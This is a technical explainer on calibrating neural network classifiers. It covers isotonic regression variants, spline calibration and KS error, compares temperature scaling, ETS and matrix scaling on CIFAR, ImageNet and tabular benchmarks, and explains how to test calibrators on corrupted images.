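| Score | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
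| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes decrease only once, from 1 at a score of 0.60 to 0 at 0.70. Merging those two predictions gives both a value of 0.5, and the sequence then never decreases. The total squared error is 0.5, compared with about 1.0 for the original scores.

One merger can cause others. Suppose there were a seventh prediction, with a score of 0.97, and it was wrong. It would first merge with the prediction at 0.95, forming a block with a value of 0.5. That is below the value of 1 at 0.90, so the block would merge with the prediction there and rise to 0.67, then merge with the one at 0.80 and rise to 0.75. The top four scores would all get a confidence of 0.75.

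Merging is the right step because a block's squared error grows as its value moves away from the average of its outcomes. Suppose the lower block has the higher average, but the constraint forbids giving it the higher value. If the two values differ, moving one of them towards the other always reduces the error, so the best permitted values are equal. The best shared value is the average of all the outcomes in both blocks. After sorting, PAV takes linear time, according to *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012).

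This argument requires only that the loss grow with distance from the average, which is true of every proper scoring rule for two outcomes. The same curve therefore minimises all of these rules on the calibration set, including the NLL, as Arad and Rosset (2025) prove in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*. With TS, by contrast, the temperature depends on whether the practitioner minimises the NLL or the squared error.

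Within each block, the corrected confidence equals the observed accuracy. The calibration error on the calibration set is therefore always zero, so it doesn't measure calibration on new images. Fitting the curve on the network's own training images would be worse. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* describes a case where a two-class model ranks every negative training example below every positive one, so isotonic regression returns only zeros and ones. Similarly, a network that classifies all its training images correctly would get a confidence of 1 at every score.

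The flat steps also remove differences between predictions. In the example, scores of 0.80 and 0.95 both become a confidence of 1, so the corrected values can't be used to pick the less certain prediction for checking. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists this loss of detail as a drawback of the method. The steps can increase the part of the Brier score that depends on how well the outputs separate the classes.

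Interpolation removes most of the steps. Centred isotonic regression, which Berta and colleagues test in *CalArena*, plots each block's accuracy at the block's average score and connects the points with straight lines. The merged block in the example has an average score of 0.65, so a score of 0.60 now gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Calibration in Context* (2026) interpolates similarly so that different scores keep different corrected values.

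### Exact zeros and ones

Isotonic regression gives the highest scores a confidence of exactly 1 whenever the single highest-scoring calibration prediction is right, and the lowest scores exactly 0 whenever the lowest-scoring one is wrong. In the six-prediction example, three correct answers are enough to set the confidence to 1 for every score from 0.80 upwards. If the true accuracy in that range were 85%, three correct answers in a row would still occur 61% of the time.

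If the model gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, the average NLL over the whole test set is infinite. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) argues that this is almost certain to happen on a large enough test set if there is some chance that a positive example scores below everything in the calibration set, where the curve is normally zero.

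Isotonic regression can assign a confidence of exactly 1 to wrong predictions even when the calibration set is large. Suppose that accuracy near the top of the score range is 99%. On average, 99 correct predictions will then score higher than the first error, and isotonic regression gives all of them a confidence of 1. In a calibration set of 5,000 images, those are about the top 2% of scores. Of 10,000 test images, about 200 would therefore get a confidence of exactly 1, and about two of those would be wrong.

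Software often replaces zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the loss on each of these errors 34.5 instead of infinite. The reported NLL then depends partly on that arbitrary choice. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, so isotonic regression can improve the Brier score while worsening the NLL. On both of *CalArena*'s collections of binary tabular experiments, isotonic regression slightly improved the average Brier score but raised the average NLL, by 0.16 on the larger collection and 0.03 on the smaller. Centred isotonic regression raised the NLL by almost as much, because drawing lines between blocks doesn't change the zeros and ones at the ends.

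Venn-Abers calibration avoids exact zeros and ones without an arbitrary constant. For each new prediction, it runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new score added to the calibration set as a wrong prediction and once as a right one. In the six-prediction example, a new score of 0.92 gets p₀ = 0.67 from the first run and p₁ = 1 from the second. The usual formula combines them into

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}=\frac{1}{1-0.67+1}=0.75$$

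The result is always strictly between 0 and 1, because the new prediction's block contains at least one wrong answer in the first run and at least one right answer in the second. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ means there are few calibration predictions near that score.

### One curve per class, or one for all

The isotonic regression described so far corrects only the confidence of the top prediction. Correcting the whole probability vector requires a multi-class version. The oldest one, which Zhang and colleagues call IROvA, fits a separate curve for each class. For the class "cat", the score is the probability the network assigns to "cat" on each calibration image, and the outcome is 1 if the image shows a cat. For a new image, IROvA passes each class probability through the curve for that class and divides the results by their sum.

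Separate curves for each class can correct errors that differ between classes, such as often mistaking dogs for cats, but they can also change the predicted class. For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, their curves might turn these into 0.36, 0.45 and 0.09. Dividing by the sum, 0.90, gives 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so the prediction changes from the first class to the second. This change raises accuracy if the network overpredicts the first class, and usually lowers it if the difference between the curves is noise.

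The curves are likely to be noisy because each has few positive examples. A calibration set of 5,000 CIFAR-100 images contains about 50 of each class, and one of 25,000 ImageNet images contains about 25. The zeros described above also become much more common. Isotonic regression maps every probability below that of the lowest-scoring positive example to exactly 0. With 50 positives, a new image of the same class has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lower than all of them, so about 2% of test images would have a probability of zero for their true class. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, those images alone would add about 0.7 to the average NLL.

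Arad and Rosset report that one-vs-all isotonic regression (IROvA) raised the negative log-likelihood of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 from 0.42 to 1.36. It also lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 86.5%.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a second version, IRM, that uses a single curve for all classes. It has three steps:

1. Pool every class probability on every calibration image into one list. Each entry has an outcome of 1 if its class is the true one and 0 otherwise, so 5,000 images with 100 classes give 500,000 entries.
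2. Run PAV on the whole list to get one curve, g.
3. Add a tiny slope, replacing g(a) with g(a) + εa for a very small positive ε, so that the curve has no flat steps.

For a new image, IRM applies this curve to every class probability and divides the results by their sum. The curve is strictly increasing and the divisor is the same for every class, so the classes keep their order and IRM preserves accuracy. Without the extra slope, two classes on the same flat step would tie.

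IRM also assigns a probability of zero to the true class far less often. Its list has 5,000 positive entries instead of 50, so the chance that a new image's true class scores below all of them is about 1 in 5,000. On the same vision transformer, a pooled fit of this kind gave an NLL of 0.41 and left accuracy unchanged.

Temperature scaling and multi-class isotonic regression (IRM) both apply the same increasing curve to every class. Temperature scaling uses g(a) = a^(1/T), which has one parameter, while IRM uses whatever increasing curve fits the data. Because the curve is the same for every class, neither method can correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs.

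The tiny slope also keeps IRM from losing information. Zhang and colleagues prove that IRM never turns two different probability vectors into the same one, so any change in the Brier score equals the change in squared calibration error. IROvA can merge different vectors, in which case the change in the Brier score understates how much calibration improved.

Their third option, IROvA-TS, applies TS first and then IROvA to the scaled probabilities. They describe the first step as a baseline that reduces the variance of the second. With two classes, the TS step should make almost no difference, because PAV uses only the order of the scores and TS leaves that order unchanged. With more classes, TS can reorder the images, because the scaled probability of a class also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The benefit of IROvA-TS must therefore come mainly from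 ranking the images better within each class. Like plain IROvA, it can change the predicted class and give a class a probability of zero.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many calibration images the other two methods needed to match the ECE that IRM reached with 128. The table gives these numbers as multiples of 128, with the range over four networks per dataset.

| Method | Curves | Keeps the predicted class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
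|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | One for all classes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IROvA | One per class | No | 1.8–3.2 | 24–59 | 226–282 |
| IROvA-TS | One per class, after TS | No | 1.7–2.9 | 11–43 | 99–180 |

On ImageNet, IROvA needed about 29,000 to 36,000 images to match IRM's performance with 128. Pooling helps more as the number of classes grows, but a single curve may also miss more class-specific errors. With ten classes and several thousand images, IROvA's extra flexibility has little downside.

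IROvA and IRM both fit their curves before dividing by the sum, so the division can distort the fitted values. Suppose IRM's curve turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The division then raises the first value from its fitted value of 0.50 to 0.56. Arad and Rosset propose a pooled curve that minimises the NLL of the final probabilities, after the division. This problem is no longer convex, so PAV cannot solve it. They start from PAV's blocks and make small random changes to the block values, which took about 15 minutes on ImageNet. This version had a better average NLL rank than the ordinary pooled fit on all seven of their datasets.

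Their second method sorts each image's probabilities from highest to lowest and uses their running totals to estimate the chance that the true class is among the top one, the top two, and so on. The probability of the third-ranked class, for example, is the estimate for the top three minus the estimate for the top two. If two neighbouring estimates are equal, the difference is zero, so this method also needs a small constant to keep the NLL finite. The method took about two hours on ImageNet.

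### From isotonic steps to a smooth curve

Isotonic regression can also be described with a graph, and this description leads directly to spline calibration. With the six predictions in order of score, the graph shows the number of correct answers so far against the number of predictions so far. Its points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 4). The slope over any stretch is the accuracy of the predictions in it.

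The highest convex curve that never rises above the points runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (3, 1), then to (6, 4). Its slopes are 0, 0.5 and 1, the same values that PAV produced. The slopes always match the PAV values, and the fit never decreases because a convex curve never becomes less steep. Spline calibration uses the same graph but fits a smooth curve to it.

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, introduced the method. To correct the confidence of the top prediction, it works as follows:

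1. Sort the N calibration images by confidence, from lowest to highest.
2. Go through them in order and keep a running total h_i, which starts at zero and rises by 1/N at each correct prediction. Its final value is the accuracy.
3. Plot h_i against i/N and fit a cubic spline with six evenly spaced knots by least squares.
4. Differentiate the spline. Its slope at i/N is the corrected confidence for the i-th lowest score.
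5. For a new image, find the calibration scores just below and just above its confidence, and interpolate between their corrected values.

A cubic spline is a series of cubic polynomials that meet at points called knots, where their heights, slopes and second derivatives agree. Gupta and colleagues also set the second derivative to zero at both ends. The height at any point on the curve is then a weighted sum of the heights at the six knots, so linear algebra gives the least-squares solution without an iterative search. The fit takes much less time than running the network on one image.

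The running total is easier to smooth than the outcomes because the outcomes jump between 0 and 1, while with 5,000 images the total never moves by more than 0.0002 at a time. Taking the slope brings back some of the noise, but using few knots limits how much. Six knots divide 5,000 images into five groups of 1,000.

### Why the slope is the probability of being correct

Write S for the confidence of a random prediction and C for the event that it is correct. Let s(t) be the score that a fraction t of predictions do not exceed, so that s(0.5) is the median confidence. With unlimited data, the running total becomes

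$$h(t)=P\bigl(C \text{ and } S\le s(t)\bigr)=\int_0^{s(t)} P(C\mid S=\sigma)\,f(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

where f is the probability density of the scores. Differentiating with the chain rule gives

$$h'(t)=P\bigl(C\mid S=s(t)\bigr)\,f(s(t))\,s'(t)$$

By the definition of s(t), the probability that S is at most s(t) equals t. Differentiating both sides of that statement gives f(s(t)) s'(t) = 1. The last two factors therefore cancel, leaving

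$$h'(t)=P\bigl(C\mid S=s(t)\bigr)$$

So the slope at t is the probability that a prediction with score s(t) is correct. This holds because the horizontal axis is the fraction of predictions rather than the score, so steps of the same length contain the same share of the predictions, whether the scores there are crowded or sparse.

The proof assumes that the scores have a density, which excludes large groups of identical scores. Very confident networks can violate this assumption, because floating-point rounding turns many confidences into exactly 1. The order of tied images is then arbitrary, but it affects the slope within the group. Averaging the outcomes of tied images before fitting would remove the dependence on order.

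Another method with almost the same name, from Lucena's *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (2018), fits the accuracy curve itself, using a smoothing spline to map scores to probabilities. According to Berta and colleagues, the fit minimises a loss on the calibration outcomes plus a penalty on curvature. The penalty controls the smoothness, whereas in Gupta and colleagues' method the number of knots does. Results for one method do not automatically apply to the other, and *CalArena* tests them separately.

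### Kolmogorov-Smirnov error

The same running totals give a measure of calibration that needs no bins. Alongside h_i, keep a second total, h̃_i, that rises at each image by its confidence divided by N. If the model is calibrated, the two totals should stay close together all the way. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error is the largest gap between them:

$$\text{KS}=\max_i\,\bigl|h_i-\tilde h_i\bigr|$$

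Gupta and colleagues took the idea from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions through their cumulative curves.

If a network is overconfident at every score, the cumulative gap between confidence and accuracy grows with the score and is largest at the highest score. The KS error is then average confidence minus accuracy, which is also the exact ECE, without binning or sampling error. The KS error also equals the exact ECE if the network is underconfident at every score. If the network is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others, the errors partly cancel and the KS error is smaller than the ECE.

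The 100 predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE show how it differs from the KS error. After the 40 predictions at confidence 0.60, the running totals, divided by 100, are 0.26 for correct answers and 0.24 for confidence, a gap of 0.02. After the other 60, they are 0.77 and 0.81. If the correct answers are spread evenly within each group, the largest gap, which is the KS error, is 0.04, half the ECE of 0.08. A network that alternated many times between overconfidence and underconfidence could have a tiny KS error and a large ECE.

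### Results on clean images

Gupta and colleagues tested the spline on 13 combinations of network and dataset, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Their main measure was the KS error of the top prediction. The spline had a lower KS error than TS in 9 of the 13 cases and was worse by less than 0.3 percentage points in the other 4. They did not compare the spline with isotonic regression.

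One of the clearest improvements was for DenseNet-161 on ImageNet. The Brier score in the table is based on whether each top prediction is right or wrong, so it measures only the confidence in that prediction.

| Measure | No calibrator | TS | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS error | 5.72% | 0.74% | 0.41% |
| ECE with 25 bins | 5.72% | 2.06% | 0.80% |
| Brier score of the top prediction | 0.1217 | 0.1185 | 0.1173 |

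Before calibration, the KS error and the ECE are equal, as expected for a network that is overconfident at nearly all scores. After TS, the ECE is almost three times the KS error. TS must therefore have left some predictions overconfident and others underconfident, as typically happens when one temperature is applied to errors of different sizes. The spline removed more of these errors than TS did.

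Its KS error of 0.41% is already close to the limit of what the test set can measure. Even for a perfectly calibrated network, chance makes the two running totals differ. With 25,000 test images and a Brier score like the one in the table, the expected KS error from chance is about 0.27%. Some of the differences between TS and the spline on the smaller CIFAR test sets are about this size, so the count of 9 out of 13 is weak evidence.

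The KS error also favours the spline, because the spline is fitted to the running total of correct answers and the KS error measures the distance from that same total. Histogram binning has a similar advantage when the measure is ECE. When measured by ECE with 25 bins, the spline beat TS in only 6 of the 13 cases, although Gupta and colleagues used 13 knots instead of 6 for that comparison.

The ImageNet results are more convincing because the spline beat temperature scaling on both networks tested, by KS error, ECE and the Brier score, which doesn't inherently favor either method. The ImageNet fits used 25,000 calibration images, compared with 5,000 for the CIFAR networks. A flexible curve probably needs the larger set to show a reliable advantage over a single temperature.

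### What the spline leaves open

The top-prediction version corrects only the probability of the class the network has already chosen, so it cannot change the predicted class. It also doesn't produce a full probability vector, so one cannot compute NLL over all classes. Scaling the other probabilities so that everything sums to one can produce contradictions. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the spline lowers the first to 0.30. Sharing out the remaining 0.70 in proportion gives the second class 0.63, which is higher than the predicted class's 0.30.

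Gupta and colleagues also fit separate splines to the second-ranked class, the third-ranked class and so on. For the second-ranked class with DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, the spline reduced the KS error from 1.69% to 0.18%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.04%. Correcting every rank this way can change predictions, but accuracy moved by at most 0.17 percentage points in any of the 13 cases.

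The basic fit doesn't constrain the slope to lie between 0 and 1. A network that is almost always right at high confidence needs a slope close to 1 there, and a small wiggle in the spline can push it above 1. Gupta and colleagues tested a version that constrains the slope to the valid range, but all their reported results use the unconstrained fit. Anyone using the method should at least clip its output, preferably to slightly inside 0 and 1 so that the NLL stays finite.

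The slope can also fall as the score rises, in which case a more confident prediction gets a lower corrected confidence. This may be a real feature of the network, but with few images it is more likely to be noise. A simple constraint could prevent such decreases. The second derivative of a cubic spline is linear between knots, so requiring it to be non-negative at the six knots makes the corrected confidence non-decreasing everywhere.

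Both methods also need a rule for scores outside the range of the calibration set. The spline method interpolates between two calibration scores, but a score below the lowest one has a calibration score only above it. For isotonic regression, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses an option in the scikit-learn software library that treats such a score as the nearest one in the range. In the six-prediction example, this would turn every confidence below 0.55 into 0 because of one wrong answer. TS gives a smoothly varying answer for any score, but outside the range it also extrapolates, using a temperature fitted to other predictions.

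## Choosing a calibrator when test data match the calibration data

A calibrator with one parameter needs little data but may be too simple to correct the network's miscalibration. Fitting a separate curve for each class can correct many more kinds of miscalibration but needs far more labelled images. The better choice therefore depends mainly on the size of the calibration set and the number of classes. The rankings below come from in-domain data, and a later section covers whether they hold on corrupted images.

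### Three requirements

Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for a calibrator: it should preserve accuracy, be data-efficient (work well with few labelled examples), and be expressive (given enough data, come close to the true relation between the network's outputs and the class probabilities). They found that no existing method met all three and designed ETS and IRM to come closer to doing so.

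| Method | Keeps the predicted class | Calibration data needed | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS | Yes | Very little | Logits that are too large or too small overall |
| ETS | Yes | Little | The same, and confidence that needs a ceiling |
| IRM | Yes | Moderate | Any increasing curve shared by all classes |
| IROvA | No | A lot, and more with more classes | A different increasing curve for each class |
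| IROvA-TS | No | Less than IROvA | Much the same as IROvA |
| Spline for the top prediction | Yes | Probably moderate | Any smooth curve, but only for the confidence |
| Structured matrix scaling | No | Adapts to the amount available | Bias towards particular classes, and confusion between them |

The entry for how much data the spline needs is a guess, because Gupta and colleagues never fitted it on fewer than 5,000 images. The spline has only six knots, so it should need less data than a free-form isotonic curve.

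### The comparison of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods, except the spline and structured matrix scaling, on twelve networks. They trained four on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, and used four pretrained networks for ImageNet. For each CIFAR network, they split 15,000 held-out images into 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. For ImageNet, they used 25,000 images for calibration and 25,000 for testing. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

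Their ECE uses a kernel density estimate instead of bins. It compares each confidence with a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby confidences. The table shows three of the twelve networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-10 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | ImageNet, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 12.22% | 5.09% |
| TS | 1.61% | 1.55% | 1.72% |
| ETS | 1.61% | 1.54% | 1.33% |
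| IRM | 1.02% | 3.32% | 2.13% |
| IROvA | 0.99% | 4.48% | 3.97% |
| IROvA-TS | 0.97% | 2.22% | 3.01% |

These numbers are dated, since none of the network designs is newer than 2017, but the reversal between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet columns is still instructive. IROvA fits one curve per class, with about 500 positive examples for each of the 10 CIFAR-10 curves and about 25 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet curves.

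The CIFAR-10 network's calibration errors also follow a pattern that one temperature can't correct. TS removed only about a third of the ECE, and the extra weights in ETS didn't help. IRM, which fits a single curve for all classes, got almost as low an ECE as IROvA, which fits one for each class. Nearly all of the improvement over TS therefore came from letting the curve take any increasing shape, rather than from fitting each class separately. But ten classes alone don't make isotonic regression the better choice. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-40, TS had an ECE of 1.04%, against 1.18% for IRM and 1.16% for IROvA.

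ECE overstates how well IROvA performs on ImageNet. For DenseNet-161, IROvA lowered ECE by about a percentage point but raised the Brier score by 0.005, while TS and ETS each lowered the Brier score by 0.004.

### How the results change with more calibration data

To see how much calibration data each method needs, Zhang and colleagues varied the calibration set from 128 images up to 10,000 for CIFAR and 45,000 for ImageNet. They kept 5,000 images for testing and ran 100 repetitions.

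As the calibration set grows, the ECE of TS and ETS falls fastest and then levels off. It falls quickly for TS because every image helps to estimate the same number, the temperature. In the earlier two-class example with an accuracy of 0.90, estimating the corrected confidence from 128 images gives a standard error of about 0.027, and 5,000 images reduce it to 0.004. The remaining error comes from the shape of the correction, which more data can't change. For the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, TS had an ECE of 1.61% with 5,000 calibration images and 1.67% with 10,000.

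With small calibration sets, IROvA has a much higher ECE and also loses accuracy. With 128 ImageNet images, at least 872 of the 1,000 classes have no positive example. Every outcome for such a class is 0, so its curve is zero everywhere and the calibrated network can never predict that class. IROvA-TS, which applies TS first, has the same problem and also lost a lot of accuracy on small sets. Both methods needed a large calibration set to recover the lost accuracy.

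With enough data, IROvA can overtake TS. The results at fixed sizes show roughly where this happens:

- **CIFAR-10, 5,000 images (500 per class).** IROvA was ahead of TS on two of the four networks and about 0.1 percentage points behind on the other two.
- **CIFAR-100, 5,000 images (50 per class).** IROvA was behind on all four. IROvA-TS was already ahead on one, the Wide ResNet, at 2.92% against 3.24%.
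- **ImageNet, 25,000 images (25 per class).** IROvA was behind on all four, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

As a rough rule, a separate curve for each class is worth trying once there are a few hundred calibration images per class. For ImageNet that would mean several hundred thousand images. IRM needs far less data, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it stops improving with more data, because a single curve can't correct errors that differ between classes.

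In *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison of more than 20 calibrators shows a similar pattern when calibration error is measured class by class. On four networks for ten-class datasets, isotonic regression had lower error than TS on two, tied on one and had higher error on one. On all three CIFAR-100 networks, its error was higher by 0.006 to 0.011. The paper's own calibrator leaves the predicted class unchanged and had the best average on all ten measures of top-prediction calibration. This result is promising, but the calibrator's inventors ran the test themselves.

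Zhang and colleagues recommended ETS for general use, and IRM where the formula behind ETS doesn't fit the network's errors. For badly calibrated networks with many classes, they recommended IROvA-TS if the calibration set is large and it is acceptable for predicted labels to change. Their ImageNet results at 25,000 images don't support this last recommendation. IROvA-TS had an ECE of 3.0% to 3.1% on the four networks, compared with 1.3% to 2.0% for ETS. They expected IROvA-TS to do better than ETS with enough images, but didn't have enough to confirm this in every case.

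### The CalArena benchmark of 2026

The most extensive current evidence comes from the *CalArena* benchmark. Berta and colleagues ran 1,791 experiments, each pairing a dataset with a trained model, and all but 41 used tabular data. The tabular models range from logistic regression and boosted trees to recent foundation models, and the vision models range from LeNet to ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT.

A calibrator's win rate is the share of competing methods that it beats on Brier score improvement in an experiment, averaged over all experiments. "No calibration" counts as a competing method.

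Across the three multi-class benchmarks other than ImageNet, structured matrix scaling has the highest average win rate. Structured vector scaling, which adds similar penalties to vector scaling, is second, and vector scaling without penalties is third. Lucena's smoothing spline (not the spline of Gupta and colleagues), with one curve per class, is fourth. The table gives the average reduction in the Brier score, so a negative number means that the calibrator made the score worse.

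| Method | Classical tabular models (520 experiments) | Recent tabular models (84) | Vision, except ImageNet (20) | ImageNet (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.0517 | Not run |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.0052 | 0.0002 | 0.0480 | 0.0033 |
| Smoothing spline per class | 0.0052 | 0.0003 | 0.0439 | Not run |
| ETS | 0.0042 | 0.0000 | 0.0406 | 0.0042 |
| TS | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.0409 | 0.0032 |
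| IROvA | 0.0045 | −0.0006 | 0.0416 | −0.0146 |

On the smaller vision tasks, which have up to 200 classes, structured matrix scaling beat about 95% of its competitors and raised accuracy by an average of 0.83 percentage points. A method that never changes the predicted class can't lower accuracy, but it can't raise it either. The advantage of structured matrix scaling is much smaller if only the confidence of the top prediction matters. On the same tasks, it lowered the ECE by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for TS and ETS.

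The ranking is different on ImageNet, where ETS came first with a win rate of almost 1. Berta and colleagues did not run any form of matrix scaling there because it has too many parameters. IROvA lowered accuracy by a percentage point and raised the NLL by 4.6, largely because of the exact zeros described earlier.

ETS's lead may depend partly on the measure. On ImageNet, it lowered the NLL by only 0.026, while TS lowered it by 0.040. This is odd, because ETS includes TS as a special case and Berta and colleagues describe both methods as minimising the NLL. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since ETS has only two more free parameters than TS. Berta and colleagues adapted their ETS code from that of Zhang and colleagues, who minimised the Brier score, so the adapted code may do the same. If so, some of ETS's lead in the Brier score comes from the choice of loss rather than from greater flexibility.

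Recent tabular models gained almost nothing from any calibrator, and TS and IROvA made them slightly worse, so it is worth checking whether a model needs calibrating.

With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration perform best. All three are variants of logistic regression. Platt scaling is TS plus a constant, quadratic scaling adds a term in the squared logit, and beta calibration gives log p and log(1 − p) separate multipliers. Unlike TS, all three can correct a general bias towards one class. The spline of Gupta and colleagues was included only in these two-class tests. By average Brier improvement, it ranked 7th and 4th of 20 on the two tabular benchmarks and 15th on the small vision one. On the same three benchmarks, ETS ranked 3rd, 8th and 11th, TS ranked 11th, 11th and 12th, and isotonic regression ranked 12th, 10th and 8th.

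These results support the 2020 advice for problems with around a thousand classes, where ETS is still a strong default and separate isotonic curves do harm. With fewer classes, they contradict that advice if the calibrator may change the predicted class, because structured matrix scaling does better than ETS. The newer results suggest that, for flexibility, a parametric formula with many parameters works better than the isotonic regression Zhang and colleagues used in 2020, as long as the penalties suit the amount of data. Unregularised matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters, worsened the Brier score by 0.10 on the smaller vision tasks.

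Berta and colleagues did not test IRM or IROvA-TS, so the advice on those two methods is based on the older experiments. They also ran every method with fixed settings, and they ran only 28 multi-class vision experiments, compared with 604 tabular ones.

### A guide to choosing

The safest way to choose is to hold out part of the calibration set, fit temperature scaling and one or two alternatives on the rest, and compare their Brier scores on the held-out part. If the scores are nearly equal, temperature scaling is the better choice because it is less likely to overfit.

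The table lists alternatives to try. Its limits on calibration set size are approximate, since Zhang and colleagues varied that size for only five methods. If only the confidence in the top prediction matters and there are about 25,000 calibration images, the spline for the top prediction is another option that keeps the predicted class.

| Calibration set | Classes | If predicted labels must not change | If predicted labels may change |
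|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred examples | Any number | TS | TS |
| Several thousand | 2 | ETS | Quadratic scaling or beta calibration |
| Several thousand | 3 to 10 | ETS or IRM | Structured matrix scaling or a smoothing spline per class |
| Several thousand | About 100 | ETS | Structured matrix scaling |
| 25,000 or more | About 1,000 | ETS, or TS if NLL matters most | ETS, or structured vector scaling if NLL matters most |

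## Testing calibrators on corrupted images, and what the tests found

The rankings so far come from test images that resemble the calibration images. Researchers test the same calibrators on corrupted images by running the network on ImageNet-C or one of its CIFAR counterparts and applying the already fitted calibrator. The results depend a good deal on how they split the data and average over corruptions.

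### The test procedure

A sound test has four steps:

1. Fit the calibrator on clean labelled images only.
2. Remove the corrupted copies of those images from every test set.
3. Apply the calibrator, without refitting it, to the remaining images, both clean and at each of the five severities.
4. At each severity, report accuracy, ECE, the signed gap and NLL, with and without the calibrator.

Fitting on clean images matches the usual situation in practice, where nobody has labelled examples of the corruption to come. (Some methods fit on artificially perturbed images instead, which a later section covers.)

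Excluding the calibration images from the corrupted test sets matters mainly for ImageNet, where researchers usually take their calibration images from the same 50,000 validation images that ImageNet-C corrupts. Hekler and colleagues fit on a random tenth of these images and exclude that tenth from all 95 corrupted sets. A lightly compressed copy of a photograph produces almost the same logits as the original, so if the copies stayed in the test, a flexible calibrator that had fitted chance errors in the originals would look better than it is. The effect should be tiny for temperature scaling, which fits one parameter to thousands of images. The problem doesn't usually arise with CIFAR, because the calibration images come from the original training set and the corrupted images from the test set.

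The signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) plotted the reverse, accuracy minus confidence, for each confidence bin on CIFAR-100. Networks trained with Mixup were underconfident, and averaging the predictions of several networks made the underconfidence worse. The averaged predictions therefore needed more confidence, which the higher ECE alone would not have shown.

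Accuracy shows how hard a corruption is. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) list an ImageNet network's accuracy at the strongest level of each corruption. The network correctly classified 74.5% of clean images, 56.8% of images with changed brightness and only 6.4% of images with changed contrast. But accuracy can't replace a measure of calibration. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, the loss of calibration under corruption correlated only moderately (r = 0.63) with the loss of discrimination, the ability to rank cases correctly.

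Tests should report NLL as well as ECE because a calibrator can improve one while worsening the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this for geospatial foundation models, which are large pretrained networks for images of the Earth's surface. Under simulated cloud cover, TS was increasing ECE by the time severity reached 4, but it still lowered NLL at severity 5.

A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the fit on clean images gave T = 2, and that the corrupted images fall into two groups:

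| Predictions | Accuracy | Confidence before TS | Confidence after TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.969 |

TS makes the large group more underconfident, so the ECE rises from 0.140 to 0.181. But the NLL falls from 0.91 to 0.77, because each mistake in the small group has a loss of 3.5 instead of 6.9. TS therefore hurts someone who needs confidence to match the error rate, but helps someone who mainly fears mistakes made with near certainty.

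### Why pooling severities misleads

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.7 on every image and is right on 90% of clean images and 50% of corrupted ones. It is underconfident by 0.20 on the clean images and overconfident by 0.20 on the corrupted ones, so its ECE is 0.20 on each set. If a researcher pools equal numbers of both, the accuracy is 0.7 and the ECE is zero.

This is the same cancellation that occurs inside a wide bin, but narrower bins can't prevent it, because all the predictions have the same confidence. If every severity uses the same bins, the pooled ECE can never exceed the weighted average of the separate ones:

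$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{s}\frac{n_{s,m}}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}_{s,m}-\text{conf}_{s,m}\bigr)\Bigr|\;\le\;\sum_{s}\frac{n_s}{N}\,\text{ECE}_s$$

Here n_{s,m} is the number of predictions at severity s in bin m, n_s is the number at severity s, and N is the total. The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal only if, within each bin, no severity is overconfident while another is underconfident.

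Pooling can therefore change which calibrator looks better. A second network with the same accuracies as the one above, but a confidence of 0.9 on every image, would be perfectly calibrated on clean images and overconfident by 0.40 on corrupted ones. Both networks have an average ECE of 0.20, but the pooled ECE is zero for the first and 0.20 for the second.

When the pooled ECE is zero, 0.7 is the right probability for a person who receives clean and corrupted images in equal numbers and cannot tell them apart. But the experimenter chose those proportions, and they will be different for a camera in use.

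NLL and the Brier score are averages over individual images, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If the example has two classes, the pooled NLL is 0.61, while the correct confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 would give 0.51. Computing ECE at each severity and averaging the results also prevents cancellation between severities, but the average doesn't show at which severity a calibrator stops helping.

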